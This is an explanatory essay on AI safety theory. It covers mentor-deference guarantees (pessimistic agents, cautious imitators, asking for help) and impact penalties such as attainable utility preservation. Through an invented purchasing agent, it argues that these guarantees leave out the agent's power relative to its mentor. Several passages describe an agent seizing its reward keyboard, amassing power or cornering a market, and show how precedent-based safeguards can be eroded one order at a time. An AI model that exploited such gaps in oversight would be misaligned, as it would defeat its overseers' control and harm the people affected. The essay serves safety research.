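# Adding a limit on an agent's power to safety guarantees based on a human mentor

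## What are mentor deference and impact penalties?

Mentor deference and impact penalties are two approaches to building artificial agents that avoid serious harm without being given a complete account of what counts as harm. An agent here is a program that takes actions, receives observations, and learns to collect reward, a number its designers use to signal how well it is doing. Under mentor deference, the agent can hand a decision to a trusted human or program, and designers prove limits on the agent's behaviour based on what that mentor does. Under an impact penalty, the agent loses reward in proportion to how much its actions change, for example, the world around it or its own ability to get things done.

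Both approaches address the difficulty that designers can usually describe the task but not everything else that matters while the agent carries it out. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, start from the observation that designers cannot define the set of all bad outcomes in a complex enough environment. If they could, they could simply program the agent to avoid them. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide reward into a task part and an environment part. They argue that designers more easily get the environment part wrong, since it has to cover whatever might happen beyond the task. A reward for moving boxes across a warehouse takes one line to write, but a list of everything the robot must not crush, block or flood on the way would never end, so both approaches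 use a point of comparison instead of such a list.

### Policies, world-models and value

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions and observations. For example, a program that buys supplies for a company might receive the stock levels every morning. Part of its policy might be "When fewer than five boxes of paper remain, order from the usual supplier with probability 0.9 and from a cheaper one with probability 0.1." The policy can depend on the whole history, so it could also make the program switch suppliers after two late deliveries in a month.

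A world-model is a hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions. Given a history and an action, it assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward. For example, one world-model might predict that the cheaper supplier always delivers, while another predicts that half its parcels go missing. An agent that reasons by Bayes' rule gives each of many world-models a starting weight. After each step, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the model assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. After three successful deliveries in a row, the weight of the missing-parcels model has fallen by a factor of eight relative to that of the other model.

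Reward arrives at every step. In Cohen and Hutter's setting it lies between 0 and 1, so the purchasing program might receive 1 on each day when no shelf is empty and 0 on any other day. What the agent tries to maximise is the discounted value, which adds up future rewards and counts later ones for less:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\, r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right]$$

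Here π is the policy, ν the world-model, h the history before step t, and r the reward at each step from t onwards. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and the multiplier 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, full shelves every day have a value of 1. Empty shelves today followed by full shelves for ever have a value of 0.9, and full shelves today followed by empty ones for ever have a value of 0.1. A policy's value also depends on the world-model. For example, ordering from the cheaper supplier can have a high value under a world-model in which the parcels arrive and a low value under one in which they go missing.

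### Comparison with a mentor

A mentor is a human or a trusted policy that can choose an action for the agent when asked. For the purchasing program, the natural mentor is the employee who previously placed the orders. When the program defers, she picks the order, and the program adds her choice to its record. By deferring, the program can follow her policy without being able to compute it.

The mentor need not be especially good at the job. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) avoids the word "expert" because its results do not require a mentor who is anywhere near optimal. She also need not be a good inspector. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human who watches an agent and intervenes may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if everyone would trust her not to stumble into that sequence herself. For example,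 an experienced buyer might never sign a certain combination of contracts, yet see nothing wrong with them when a program proposes them one at a time. The mentor's actions carry information that her explicit judgement may lack, and proposals of this kind try to use it.

The crudest version would let the agent take only actions it has already seen the mentor take in the same state. Cohen and Hutter grant that this may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment. In a complex environment, the same state almost never recurs, and if the environment changes, an action that was once safe may become unsafe. For example, a standing order that was harmless in March can be ruinous in June if the supplier has tripled its price. The agent therefore has to generalise from the mentor's example, and the proposals differ mainly in how they make it generalise cautiously.

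Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent plans for the worst case among its most probable world-models and defers to its mentor when the mentor looks likely to do better. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that imitates its mentor (the "demonstrator") and asks for her help when its hypotheses about her disagree. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a reward-maximising agent whose policy must stay close to a cautious imitator of this type. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies an agent that proactively asks for help and tries to follow the mentor's policy.

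Cohen and colleagues aim for events under the imitator to turn out much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting the whole time. Matching the demonstrator's actions at a high rate isn't enough, because one mistake can change everything that follows. Earlier theory avoided this problem by assuming that the environment restarts, as it does for a driving program that receives a new car after every crash. That assumption fails for a program with only one car, and for one that imitates a sales representative, since a relationship with a client can't be restarted.

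### Comparison with a baseline

An impact penalty needs no mentor. It is a term that designers subtract from reward in proportion to how much an action changes something they want left alone. In the general form that Lindner and colleagues give, slightly abbreviated, the agent's reward in state *s* at time *t* is

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

The first term is the reward the designers wrote down. The baseline *b* is the state that some default behaviour would have produced, and *d* measures the distance between that state and the actual one. The penalty weight λ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of distance.

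Suppose a robot earns 1 for crossing a room by a shortcut that breaks a vase, and 0.9 for a slower route that disturbs nothing. Let the broken vase count as a distance of 0.5. If the penalty weight λ is 1, the shortcut nets 0.5, so the robot takes the slower route. If λ is 0.1, the shortcut nets 0.95, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase. The reward for crossing the room doesn't have to mention vases. The designers still have to choose a baseline, a measure of distance and a weight, and a poor choice of any one can make the penalty fail even if the other two are good.

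The usual baseline is doing nothing. Comparing with the starting state instead would penalize the agent for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. As Lindner and colleagues note, doing nothing is a safe default for a cleaning robot but would probably crash a car already travelling along a highway. The baseline plays roughly the same role as the mentor in the other approach, as conduct that designers are willing to treat as acceptable. It is easier to provide than a human mentor, but in some settings it is a worse guide.

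Lindner and colleagues trace the history of what impact penalties measure. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues reviewed negative side effects as one of several problems in AI safety. In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing the world with one in which the agent had been inactive from the start. In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues proposed measuring how many states the agent can no longer reach, compared with a baseline. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) shifted the focus from states to goals, using a quantity called attainable utility.

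Attainable utility is the highest expected reward that an agent could collect for a given goal from its present position. In the notation above, it is the value of the best policy when that goal sets the rewards. Someone who goes hiking can no longer reach the airport as quickly, so her attainable utility for catching a flight falls, whether or not she wants to fly. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli give the example of a factory robot that spills paint or breaks expensive equipment. The spill sets back every goal that involves a clean floor, and the broken equipment sets back the manufacture of many products. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises actions that change the agent's attainable utility compared with a baseline action.

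Some news leaves an agent's attainable utility unchanged. A taxi driver who is indifferent between destinations changes his route when a passenger gives an address, but he can achieve what he wants just as well as before. The example comes from the discussion of *Attainable Utility Theory*, an essay in the 2019 series *Reframing Impact* by Alexander Turner (writing as TurnTrout). AUP targets changes in what an agent is able to achieve, rather than changes in what it will do.

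Power is the utility an agent can attain across many goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of money, which confers power because it helps with most things a person might want, and physical restraint, which leaves a person with little power because most goals are out of reach. The paper formally defines power as the best attainable value averaged over a distribution of reward functions, after removing the reward of the present state, which the agent cannot affect, and rescaling. If every state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1, an agent stuck forever in a single state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

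A penalty on changes in attainable utility is therefore at least intended to penalize changes in power. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, describes it as a bonus that an agent keeping many goals attainable has no incentive to amass power or improve itself. So an impact penalty can limit the agent's own power as well as its effects on its surroundings. No published theorem appears to combine such a limit with a guarantee based on a mentor.

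### A buyer and an agent with a thousand times her capacity

An invented example shows why someone might want to combine mentor deference with an impact penalty. A human buyer can place up to 20 orders a day, each for one unit of goods worth $1,000. Her company trains an agent with her as its mentor. Like her, the agent picks an item and a supplier and orders one unit at a time. But she works through each order by hand, while the agent connects directly to the suppliers' systems and can place 20,000 orders a day, worth $20 million. To buy as much as the agent can in one day, she would need to work at full speed for 1,000 days, or about four years at 250 working days a year.

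Each order is for an item she buys, from a supplier she uses, and for the amount she always spends, so an auditor looking at a single order could not tell which of them had placed it. The difference is in the total. Buying twenty units of copper wire a day barely affects the market, but buying twenty thousand a day might empty the suppliers' warehouses, raise the price for everyone else, and give whoever controls the stock considerable leverage over people who need wire.

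Attainable utility quantifies the gap between the buyer and the agent. If the goal is to hold 1,000 units by midnight, worth 1 if met and 0 if not, and both start the day with an empty storeroom, the buyer's attainable utility is 0 because she would need 50 days, while the agent's is 1 because it would need 72 minutes. This difference comes only from their rates, since they start with the same storeroom and can take the same kinds of action. The same holds for any goal that requires a large stock quickly, so the agent has more power than its mentor before it places an order.

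The company trusts the buyer because of her record, but she could place at most 20 orders a day throughout it. She formed her habits under that limit and may never have asked herself whether a purchase would corner a market, because none of hers could. Her record is safe partly because of her judgement and partly because she could not buy very much, and the company cannot separate the two from the record alone. The agent can learn her judgement from her example, but the order limit does not apply to it. If the company holds the agent to her standard, what limits the total effect of its actions?

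## What do agents that defer to or imitate a mentor guarantee?

Holding the purchasing agent to the buyer's standard could mean that the agent never causes a kind of event that has not happened before, that events turn out much as they would have if the buyer had kept the job, or that the agent does almost as well as the buyer would by some measure of success. Researchers have proved a version of each guarantee, for different agents and under different assumptions.

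### Planning for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent starts with a countable set of world-models, which can be large enough to include every environment a computer program could simulate. It also has a countable set of mentor-models, which are hypotheses about the mentor's policy. It updates its weights on the mentor-models only after steps where the mentor acts.

To choose an action, the agent ranks its world-models by weight and works down the list until the models it has taken add up to more than a fixed share β of the total. It ignores the rest. It then follows the policy whose value in the worst of the remaining models is highest:

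$$\pi^{\beta}_t=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

The set $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$ contains the models that made the cut at time t, and V is the discounted value.

Suppose the purchasing program has three world-models. In the first, with weight 0.70, the cheaper supplier is reliable. In the second, with weight 0.25, the cheaper supplier delivers late. In the third, with weight 0.05, the cheaper supplier is a fraud that will empty the company's account. Staying with the usual supplier has a value of 0.8 in all three models, while switching has values of 0.9, 0.85 and 0. If β is 0.9, the program considers only the first two models, because their combined weight is 0.95. Switching then has a worst case of 0.85, so the program switches. If β is 0.96, the program must also consider the fraud model. The worst case for switching falls to 0, so the program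 stays with the usual supplier.

The agent then decides whether to act on this plan or to let the mentor choose. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the value X that the mentor would achieve if both were true. It compares X with Y, the worst-case value of its own plan, plus a random positive number Z. It defers if

$$X>Y+Z\quad\text{or}\quad Y=0$$

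For example, if X is 0.9, Y is 0.5, and Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.2. Z can be arbitrarily small, so the agent keeps some chance of deferring to the mentor as long as she would do better than it would. Values never exceed 1 but Z can, so the agent also keeps some chance of following its own plan. When Y is 0, however, the agent always defers, because it cannot rule out total loss whatever it does.

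### Earning as much reward as the mentor

In Corollary 6, Cohen and Hutter prove that the pessimistic policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's. With probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\pi^{\beta}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi^{m}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right]\ge 0$$

where μ is the true environment and π^m is the mentor's policy. Corollary 7 adds that the probability of deferring tends to 0, so the buyer gradually gets her time back.

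The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's policy stayed noticeably more valuable than the agent's. The agent would then keep deferring with a probability above some fixed positive number. It would see the results of the mentor's choices often enough that every model in its top set would come to predict them correctly over the next k steps. If the mentor's advantage appeared within those k steps, the agent's planning would find it and use it, so the advantage must lie further ahead. This holds for every k, but everything more than k steps ahead is worth at most γ^k, which shrinks towards 0 as k grows. The advantage therefore can't stay noticeable, which contradicts the assumption.

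This guarantee does not include a time by which it will be met. Cohen and Hutter would prefer a bound on how much the agent loses in finite time, but they point out that such regret bounds are impossible in fully general environments, which can contain traps an agent can never escape.

The guarantee also compares the two policies from the same history, the one the agent has produced. If the program bankrupts the company in March, neither the program nor the buyer can earn much from April on, so the program matches her. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* criticises this kind of comparison because an agent that makes an irreparable mistake still counts as successful if it does as well as possible from then on. The paper places Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee in this category. Corollary 6 therefore offers little protection against disaster, and the agent's safety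 has to come from a separate theorem.

### Never causing an event for the first time

An event, in Cohen and Hutter's sense, is any set of histories that each end in an action. "The program orders from a supplier on a sanctions list" is one. "The program takes an action that will, given everything so far, bankrupt the company within a year" is another, even if nobody could recognise such an action at the time. Theorem 11, which they call the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem, concerns an event E that has not yet happened:

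$$\Pr\left[\text{the agent never causes }E\text{ for the first time}\right]\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here w(μ) is the starting weight of the true world-model, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, but only the actions it chooses itself. The mentor may still cause E on a step when the agent defers to her. Once E has happened, the bound no longer applies.

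Cohen and Hutter prove the theorem by constructing a rival world-model, μ_E, that matches the true model μ until E happens and predicts a reward of 0 forever after. The constant c_E is the rival's starting weight divided by the true model's. Until E happens, both models assign the same probability to everything the agent observes, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factors and the ratio stays at c_E. If the buyer has never used a sanctioned supplier, data from ordinary orders cannot count against the hypothesis that using one makes every later reward 0.

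The models that the agent ignores have a combined weight of less than 1 − β. A rival with more weight than that must be in the top set, so any plan that begins by causing E has a worst-case value of 0. If another plan has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. Otherwise, Y is 0 and the agent defers. In both cases, the agent does not cause E itself.

A false model could predict the data better for a while by luck, lowering the true model's weight and the rival's with it. Doob's martingale inequality, a standard result about fair bets, limits this risk. For any c above 1, the chance that the true model's weight ever drops to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. Setting c equal to c_E·w(μ)/(1 − β) gives the bound in the theorem.

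Since c_E is a ratio of weights, c_E·w(μ) is the starting weight of the rival. Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 0.01 and the rival with a tenth of that, 0.001. The agent then avoids causing E for the first time with probability at least 0.9 if β = 0.9999, and at least 0.99 if β = 0.99999. If β = 0.999, the bound is 0, so nothing is guaranteed. The designers therefore don't have to describe E, but they need some idea of its rival's starting weight to set β. If the agent gives less weight to more complicated models, as is common, the same β will protect less well against an event that takes a long description. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could act alone for the first N steps, with the weights at the end of that period used as the starting weights. The true model's starting weight could then be quite large.

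The theorem also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's world-models. The agent must consider every world-model in some complexity class, meaning every one that a program can run within given limits on time and memory. Running the true model and checking for E must together fit within those limits. True rewards must always be at least some small positive number, so that the agent plans for a reward of 0 but never receives one.

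Finally, the agent is an idealisation. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates it, but to plan to within 0.01 of the best value with γ = 0.99, the algorithm has to look 459 steps ahead. In the smallest interesting case, with two actions, two rewards and one observation, that means going through more than 10^276 possible sequences.

### Departing from the mentor

In Corollary 12, Cohen and Hutter let E be "taking an action to which the mentor's policy gives probability 0". A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause E before the mentor does, and by definition she never does, so the probability that the agent never causes E approaches 1 as β approaches 1. However, this guarantee covers only actions that the mentor has no chance of taking. If the buyer has even a one-in-a-billion chance of approving each possible order, perhaps because she occasionally clicks the wrong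 button, the corollary doesn't exclude any order.

It also leaves the agent free to take permitted actions far more often than the mentor does. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which even an extremely pessimistic agent remains distinguishable from its mentor. The mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, so she averages 3/4. In Theorem 15, they prove that the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, however high its pessimism β is. If the mentor made every choice, an observer trying to tell a fair coin from a slightly biased one would have only a small chance of ever becoming 99% certain that the coin was biased, but with the agent in charge, the observer becomes that certain with probability 1.

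The observer's becoming 99% certain is also an event that has not happened before, so Theorem 11 applies to it if checking for it takes little enough computation. Together, the two theorems imply, though neither states, that if β is high enough, the event is certain to happen but the agent probably doesn't cause it. The first heads to convince the observer then probably comes from the mentor, on a step when the agent has deferred to her. An event that would be rare if the mentor worked alone can therefore become certain when she shares the work with the agent. This doesn't violate the precedent theorem, because the agent only has to create a situation in which one of the mentor's ordinary actions is enough to cause the event.

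Cohen and Hutter consider this freedom an advantage, because an agent that could only copy its mentor could never outperform her. They argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent should be able to use any pattern that is 99% likely to be real given the available evidence, and that humans very often miss such patterns.

Cohen and Hutter also suggest that pessimism might discourage an agent from taking control of its reward signal. Suppose the operators type in the reward at a keyboard. One world-model might treat reward as whatever number someone types, and another as how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a reason to take over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its top set expects no more reward from taking over the keyboard than the second model predicts, which is presumably little. Cohen and Hutter describe this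 as motivation and don't claim to have settled the matter.

### Acting only where the mentor-models agree

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed receives no reward. It has only a set of mentor-models, whose weights it updates whenever the mentor acts. It considers a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α, which is a small number. For example, if the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and α is 0.1 (10%), the second model passes because 0.3 is a third of 0.9, and the third fails because 0.08 is about 8% of 0.98.

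For each action, the imitator looks up the lowest probability that any of these serious models assigns to it, and takes the action on its own with that probability. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the mentor with the probability θ that is left over:

$$\theta=1-\sum_{a}\min_{\pi'\in\Pi^{\alpha}}\pi'(a)$$

Suppose one serious model assigns probability 0.9 to the buyer choosing the usual supplier and 0.1 to the cheaper one, while another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The program orders from each supplier with the lower of its two probabilities, which is 0.6 for the usual supplier and 0.1 for the cheaper one, and asks the buyer with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the first model is true, the cheaper supplier gets the order with a total probability of 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, compared with 0.1 if the buyer chose alone.

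This calculation illustrates the inequality behind the imitator's safety results. As long as the mentor's real policy π^d is among the serious models, the lowest probability for an action cannot exceed the real one. Adding the chance that the imitator asks and the mentor picks that action gives

$$\pi^{i}(a)\le(1+\theta)\,\pi^{d}(a)$$

where π^i includes the choices the mentor makes when asked. An action that the mentor would never take therefore has probability 0 under the imitator too. For other actions the excess can build up over time. If θ stays at 0.3 for ten steps, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to 1.3^10, or about 14, times as likely as it would be with the mentor in charge. For the imitator to be safe over a long period, θ has to fall.

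In Theorem 1, Cohen and colleagues prove that it does:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{3}\right]\le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^{d})}+12\right)$$

Here |𝒜| is the number of actions, and w(π^d) is the starting weight of the mentor's real policy. The imitator may never stop asking, but it must ask more and more rarely, because the sum is finite. The real policy stays among the serious models for the imitator's whole lifetime with probability at least 1 − α/w(π^d) (Theorem 2). A smaller α makes the imitator more reliable, but weakens the limit on its questions.

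Theorem 5 concerns bad events. Let p be the probability that some event B would happen within t steps if the mentor acted the whole time, and let s stand for the right-hand side of Theorem 1. Then

$$P^{i}(B\text{ and }\pi^{d}\text{ stays serious})\le\frac{t^{2}s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^{2}s}{27p}-3\ln\ln\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}$$

As p goes to 0, so does the bound. An event that the mentor would almost never cause is therefore also unlikely when the imitator acts, even without a limit on how bad the event would be. Theorem 4 limits the difference between the mentor's and the imitator's distributions of events as a whole, measured by KL divergence.

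However, the bound in Theorem 5 falls extremely slowly as p shrinks. Take a very easy case, with two actions, 100 steps, a starting weight of 1/2 for the real policy, and α = 0.05. Here p has to be below about 10^−923 before the right-hand side drops below 1 and the bound becomes informative. One reason is that B can be a perverse event, such as "the imitator asks for help far longer than usual and then something goes wrong", in which the excess has an unusually long time to build up. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better rate is possible. For now, Theorem 5 is more useful as evidence that this kind of safety can be proved than as a source of practical numbers.

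Their toy experiment had more encouraging results. The mentor works for a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12, or 531,441, possible mentor-models. A client quits if the recommendations so far fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times as well as the client's own. In runs with 20 random seeds and α set to 10^−14, no client quit, and the imitator asked the mentor about 487 times in 32,768 steps, with a reported spread of about 53.

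On most steps, no client wanted anything and every mentor-model predicted that the mentor would do nothing, so the imitator had nothing to ask. Clients needed a recommendation on about 12,300 of the steps, and the imitator asked the mentor about 4% of those and was cautious on the rest. For one possible recommendation at step 1,000 of a sample run, the serious models gave probabilities from about 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest of these.

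The theorems alone would not have predicted such a good result. If all the models start with equal weight, Theorem 1 limits the sum of θ³ to about 2 × 10^50, which is uninformative because the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. Theorem 2 is much more useful here. It shows that the chance of ever dropping the real policy is less than one in 100 million. But the experiment was built to include the real policy among the imitator's models. Its requests also arrive at random, regardless of the imitator's earlier recommendations, so it barely tests the situation that motivated the design, in which one mistake changes everything that follows.

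Cohen and colleagues say one of the main weaknesses of their approach is that the mentor's real policy must be among the models. They concede that any computational model of a real person will be somewhat wrong. They hope a close approximation would be enough, but have not proved it. The designers also have to set α well below w(π^d) without knowing w(π^d).

Theorems 4 and 5 need a further assumption, called fairness, which has two conditions. The environment must respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the mentor chose it. A supplier that gives credit to human buyers but not to software would break this condition. The mentor's choices also must not depend on which of them chose the earlier actions, as they would if the mentor were a buyer who checks less carefully once she knows that a program placed the previous orders.

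### Avoiding catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, judge the agent by its chance of getting through without a catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. At each step t, the agent receives an input x_t, such as the current stock levels, and either chooses an action y_t or asks the mentor. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and the agent's regret is the difference between the mentor's chance and its own:

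$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^{m}(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

The goal is for the expected regret to approach 0 as the number of steps T grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks for help also approaches 0. Standard learning theory usually requires only that the average regret per step approach 0, which is too weak here. For example, an agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 on each of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of avoiding it on all of them, while a mentor with a probability of 0.99999 on each step has a 99% chance. The regret is the difference between those two chances, 0.62, even though the probabilities differ by less than 0.001 on each step.

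The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor's answers, so it needs a reason to expect an answer in one situation to be useful in another. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation: if the agent faces input x and copies what the mentor did for input x′, its payoff differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between the two inputs, for some constant L. So if the buyer's choice was safe with 40 boxes in stock, the same choice with 41 boxes is nearly as safe.

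Even so, their first main result is negative. In Theorem 4.1, they prove that for any algorithm whose share of queries approaches 0, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1. Such an algorithm can therefore be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the range of inputs, from 0 to 1, into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other is slightly risky near the middle. The safe action varies from section to section, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 queries, and L is 1. At least 9,000 sections get no query, and in these the agent can only guess. It will be wrong on roughly 450,000 steps, at an average risk of 0.000025 each. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about one in 77,000, while the mentor's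 is 1. The general proof lets the number of sections grow faster than the number of queries but slower than the number of steps.

The counterexample works only if the mentor's policy can be any pattern of answers across ever more sections. The positive results exclude this by assuming that her policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of rules "reorder when stock is below some threshold" has VC dimension 1, because at any single stock level some of the rules reorder and others don't, but no rule reorders at the higher of two levels and not at the lower. Plaut and colleagues assume that the VC dimension is finite and that the inputs are random enough not to concentrate on a few points. Their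 alternative assumption is a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that covers inputs chosen one at a time by an adversary.

The algorithm has two parts. The first limits how often the agent makes mistakes. It is a version of Hedge, a standard method that keeps a weight on each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. In the second part, the agent compares the current input with the earlier inputs for which it asked for help and the mentor chose the action it is now considering. If the current input is far from all of them, the agent asks for help. Under local generalisation, this limits how bad any single mistake can be. The agent needs to know how far apart inputs are, but not L.

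Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of input dimensions. Over a million steps, these come to 0.01 and 100,000 with one dimension, and about 0.52 and 720,000 with ten. With ten dimensions, the agent would therefore ask on most steps and might still be much less safe than the mentor. A purchasing program that tracks stock levels, prices and delivery times for a few items already has more than ten dimensions, so the guarantee would take an extremely long time to become useful for it.

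An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve little else, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the approach to reward, in environments where some actions cannot be undone and the agent is never reset. In the paper's example, an agent must choose between two unlabelled actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can only find out which is which by trying one, and it cannot reverse a wrong choice, so it needs a mentor to show it the right action.

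In this later work, regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start in the same state and then act separately. If the program bankrupts the company in March, all the reward that the buyer would have earned from April onwards now counts as regret. The paper's main theorem, stated informally, is that under standard assumptions there is an algorithm whose average regret per step and share of steps with queries both approach 0, even with infinitely many states.

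The proof uses the catastrophe problem. Since the agent never sees the payoffs, its behaviour cannot depend on them, so a single run meets the safety bound for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. One can therefore choose payoffs afterwards that represent the probabilities of moving from one state to another. An agent that does nearly as well as the mentor on all of these payoffs must also reach states nearly as good as hers.

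The result depends heavily on local generalisation, which can fail if the agent measures distance badly. The paper gives the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly above 3 mm, a 3.1 mm spot would not be similar to a 3 mm one, but a measure based only on size would treat them as similar. The paper argues that the agent needs only to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, which is easier than describing every situation correctly but still far from trivial.

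### What the mentor has to be like

None of these proofs shows that the mentor is safe. The precedent theorem doesn't limit what she does when the agent defers to her, and the imitator's bound on the probability of a bad event rises with the probability that she would cause it. Plaut and colleagues note that an agent can easily match a mentor who is sure to cause a catastrophe eventually. They suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a task if no mentor is almost always safe at it.

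The proofs also differ in how well the agent must understand the buyer. The pessimistic agent uses its mentor-models only to decide when to ask, and the proof of the precedent theorem doesn't rely on them. An agent with a poor model of the buyer might ask at the wrong times, but the theorem would still hold as long as the true environment was among its world-models. The imitator needs no model of the environment, but its guarantees fail if the buyer's real policy is not among its hypotheses.

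Either agent's mentor can behave randomly and base her choices on everything that has happened so far. Plaut and colleagues instead assume that the mentor's policy gives one fixed action for each input. A buyer who grows less careful towards the end of a long week would violate that assumption, unless the input included the day and her workload.

What the mentor must be trusted to do also varies. For the imitator, it is enough that bad events would be unlikely if she did the whole job herself. For the pessimistic agent, she must also act safely in whatever situation the agent has created by the time it asks her. The same holds in Plaut and colleagues' catastrophe model, which compares her with the agent on the inputs the agent actually receives. Her record cannot fully establish that she would act safely in these situations, because an agent that can place a thousand times as many orders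 as she can may put her in situations she would never have reached alone.

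## Where do these guarantees leave out the agent's power?

The precedent theorem has no term for how powerful the agent is compared with its mentor. It limits the chance of failure to (1 − β)/(c_E·w(μ)), which depends only on the agent's pessimism and on how it weighted its world-models at the start. The limit is the same for a purchasing program that can place 20 orders a day and for one that can place 20,000. Cohen and Hutter count this as an advantage because they wanted results that hold for both advanced and weak agents. The imitator's bounds do depend on the number of steps, and a faster program takes more steps in a day, but they include no comparison between what the program can do and what the buyer could do.

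Leaving out a term for the agent's power isn't necessarily a gap, because a bound that holds at any level of power may already cover whatever a powerful agent would do. Researchers don't appear to have published an argument either way, so we have to build one from the theorems.

### What counts as a precedent

On Monday, the buyer orders one unit of copper wire. The event "someone orders copper wire" has now happened, so the precedent theorem no longer limits it. The program's 20,000 orders on Tuesday are all events of this kind, so her single order might seem to remove the theorem's limit on all of them.

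But the theorem can limit some quantities, because an event can involve a quantity. For example, "the company places its 1,001st order of the day" has never happened, and the theorem applies to it if β is high enough. How high β must be depends on the weight of the rival world-model in which a 1,001st order makes every later reward 0. Suppose this rival starts with a weight of 0.00001, while the corresponding rival for using a sanctioned supplier starts with 0.001. With β = 0.9999, the program avoids being the first to use the sanctioned supplier with probability at least 0.9, but the theorem guarantees nothing about the 1,001st order. The theorem can therefore limit only quantities that the agent already gives enough weight to as possible causes of disaster.

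The buyer can also remove the protection without noticing. If the program places 1,000 orders and then defers to her, she may order one more unit of wire, as she would on any other day. Her order is the 1,001st, and it sets a precedent for exceeding 1,000. The theorem still covers "the 1,002nd order" and "a second day with more than 1,000 orders", because these are new events with their own rivals. So the limit could rise one order at a time rather than disappear all at once.

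### A clean record at twenty orders a day

Suppose the buyer has worked for ten years and placed 50,000 orders without harming anyone. One hypothesis is that she would stop before buying enough wire to corner the market, and another is that she would keep buying for as long as the price suited her. Both assign the same probability to everything in her record, because she could never buy enough for their predictions to differ. By Bayes' rule, the record doesn't change the odds between them, and neither would another ten years at 20 orders a day.

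Cohen and Hutter touch on this when they warn about proposals that rely on a human overseer. They suggest that people might trust a mentor to avoid certain failures "by virtue of their complexity". Whatever her judgement, the mentor is safe from those failures because she would never come up with the necessary sequence of actions. An agent that can search far more plans than she can doesn't have that protection.

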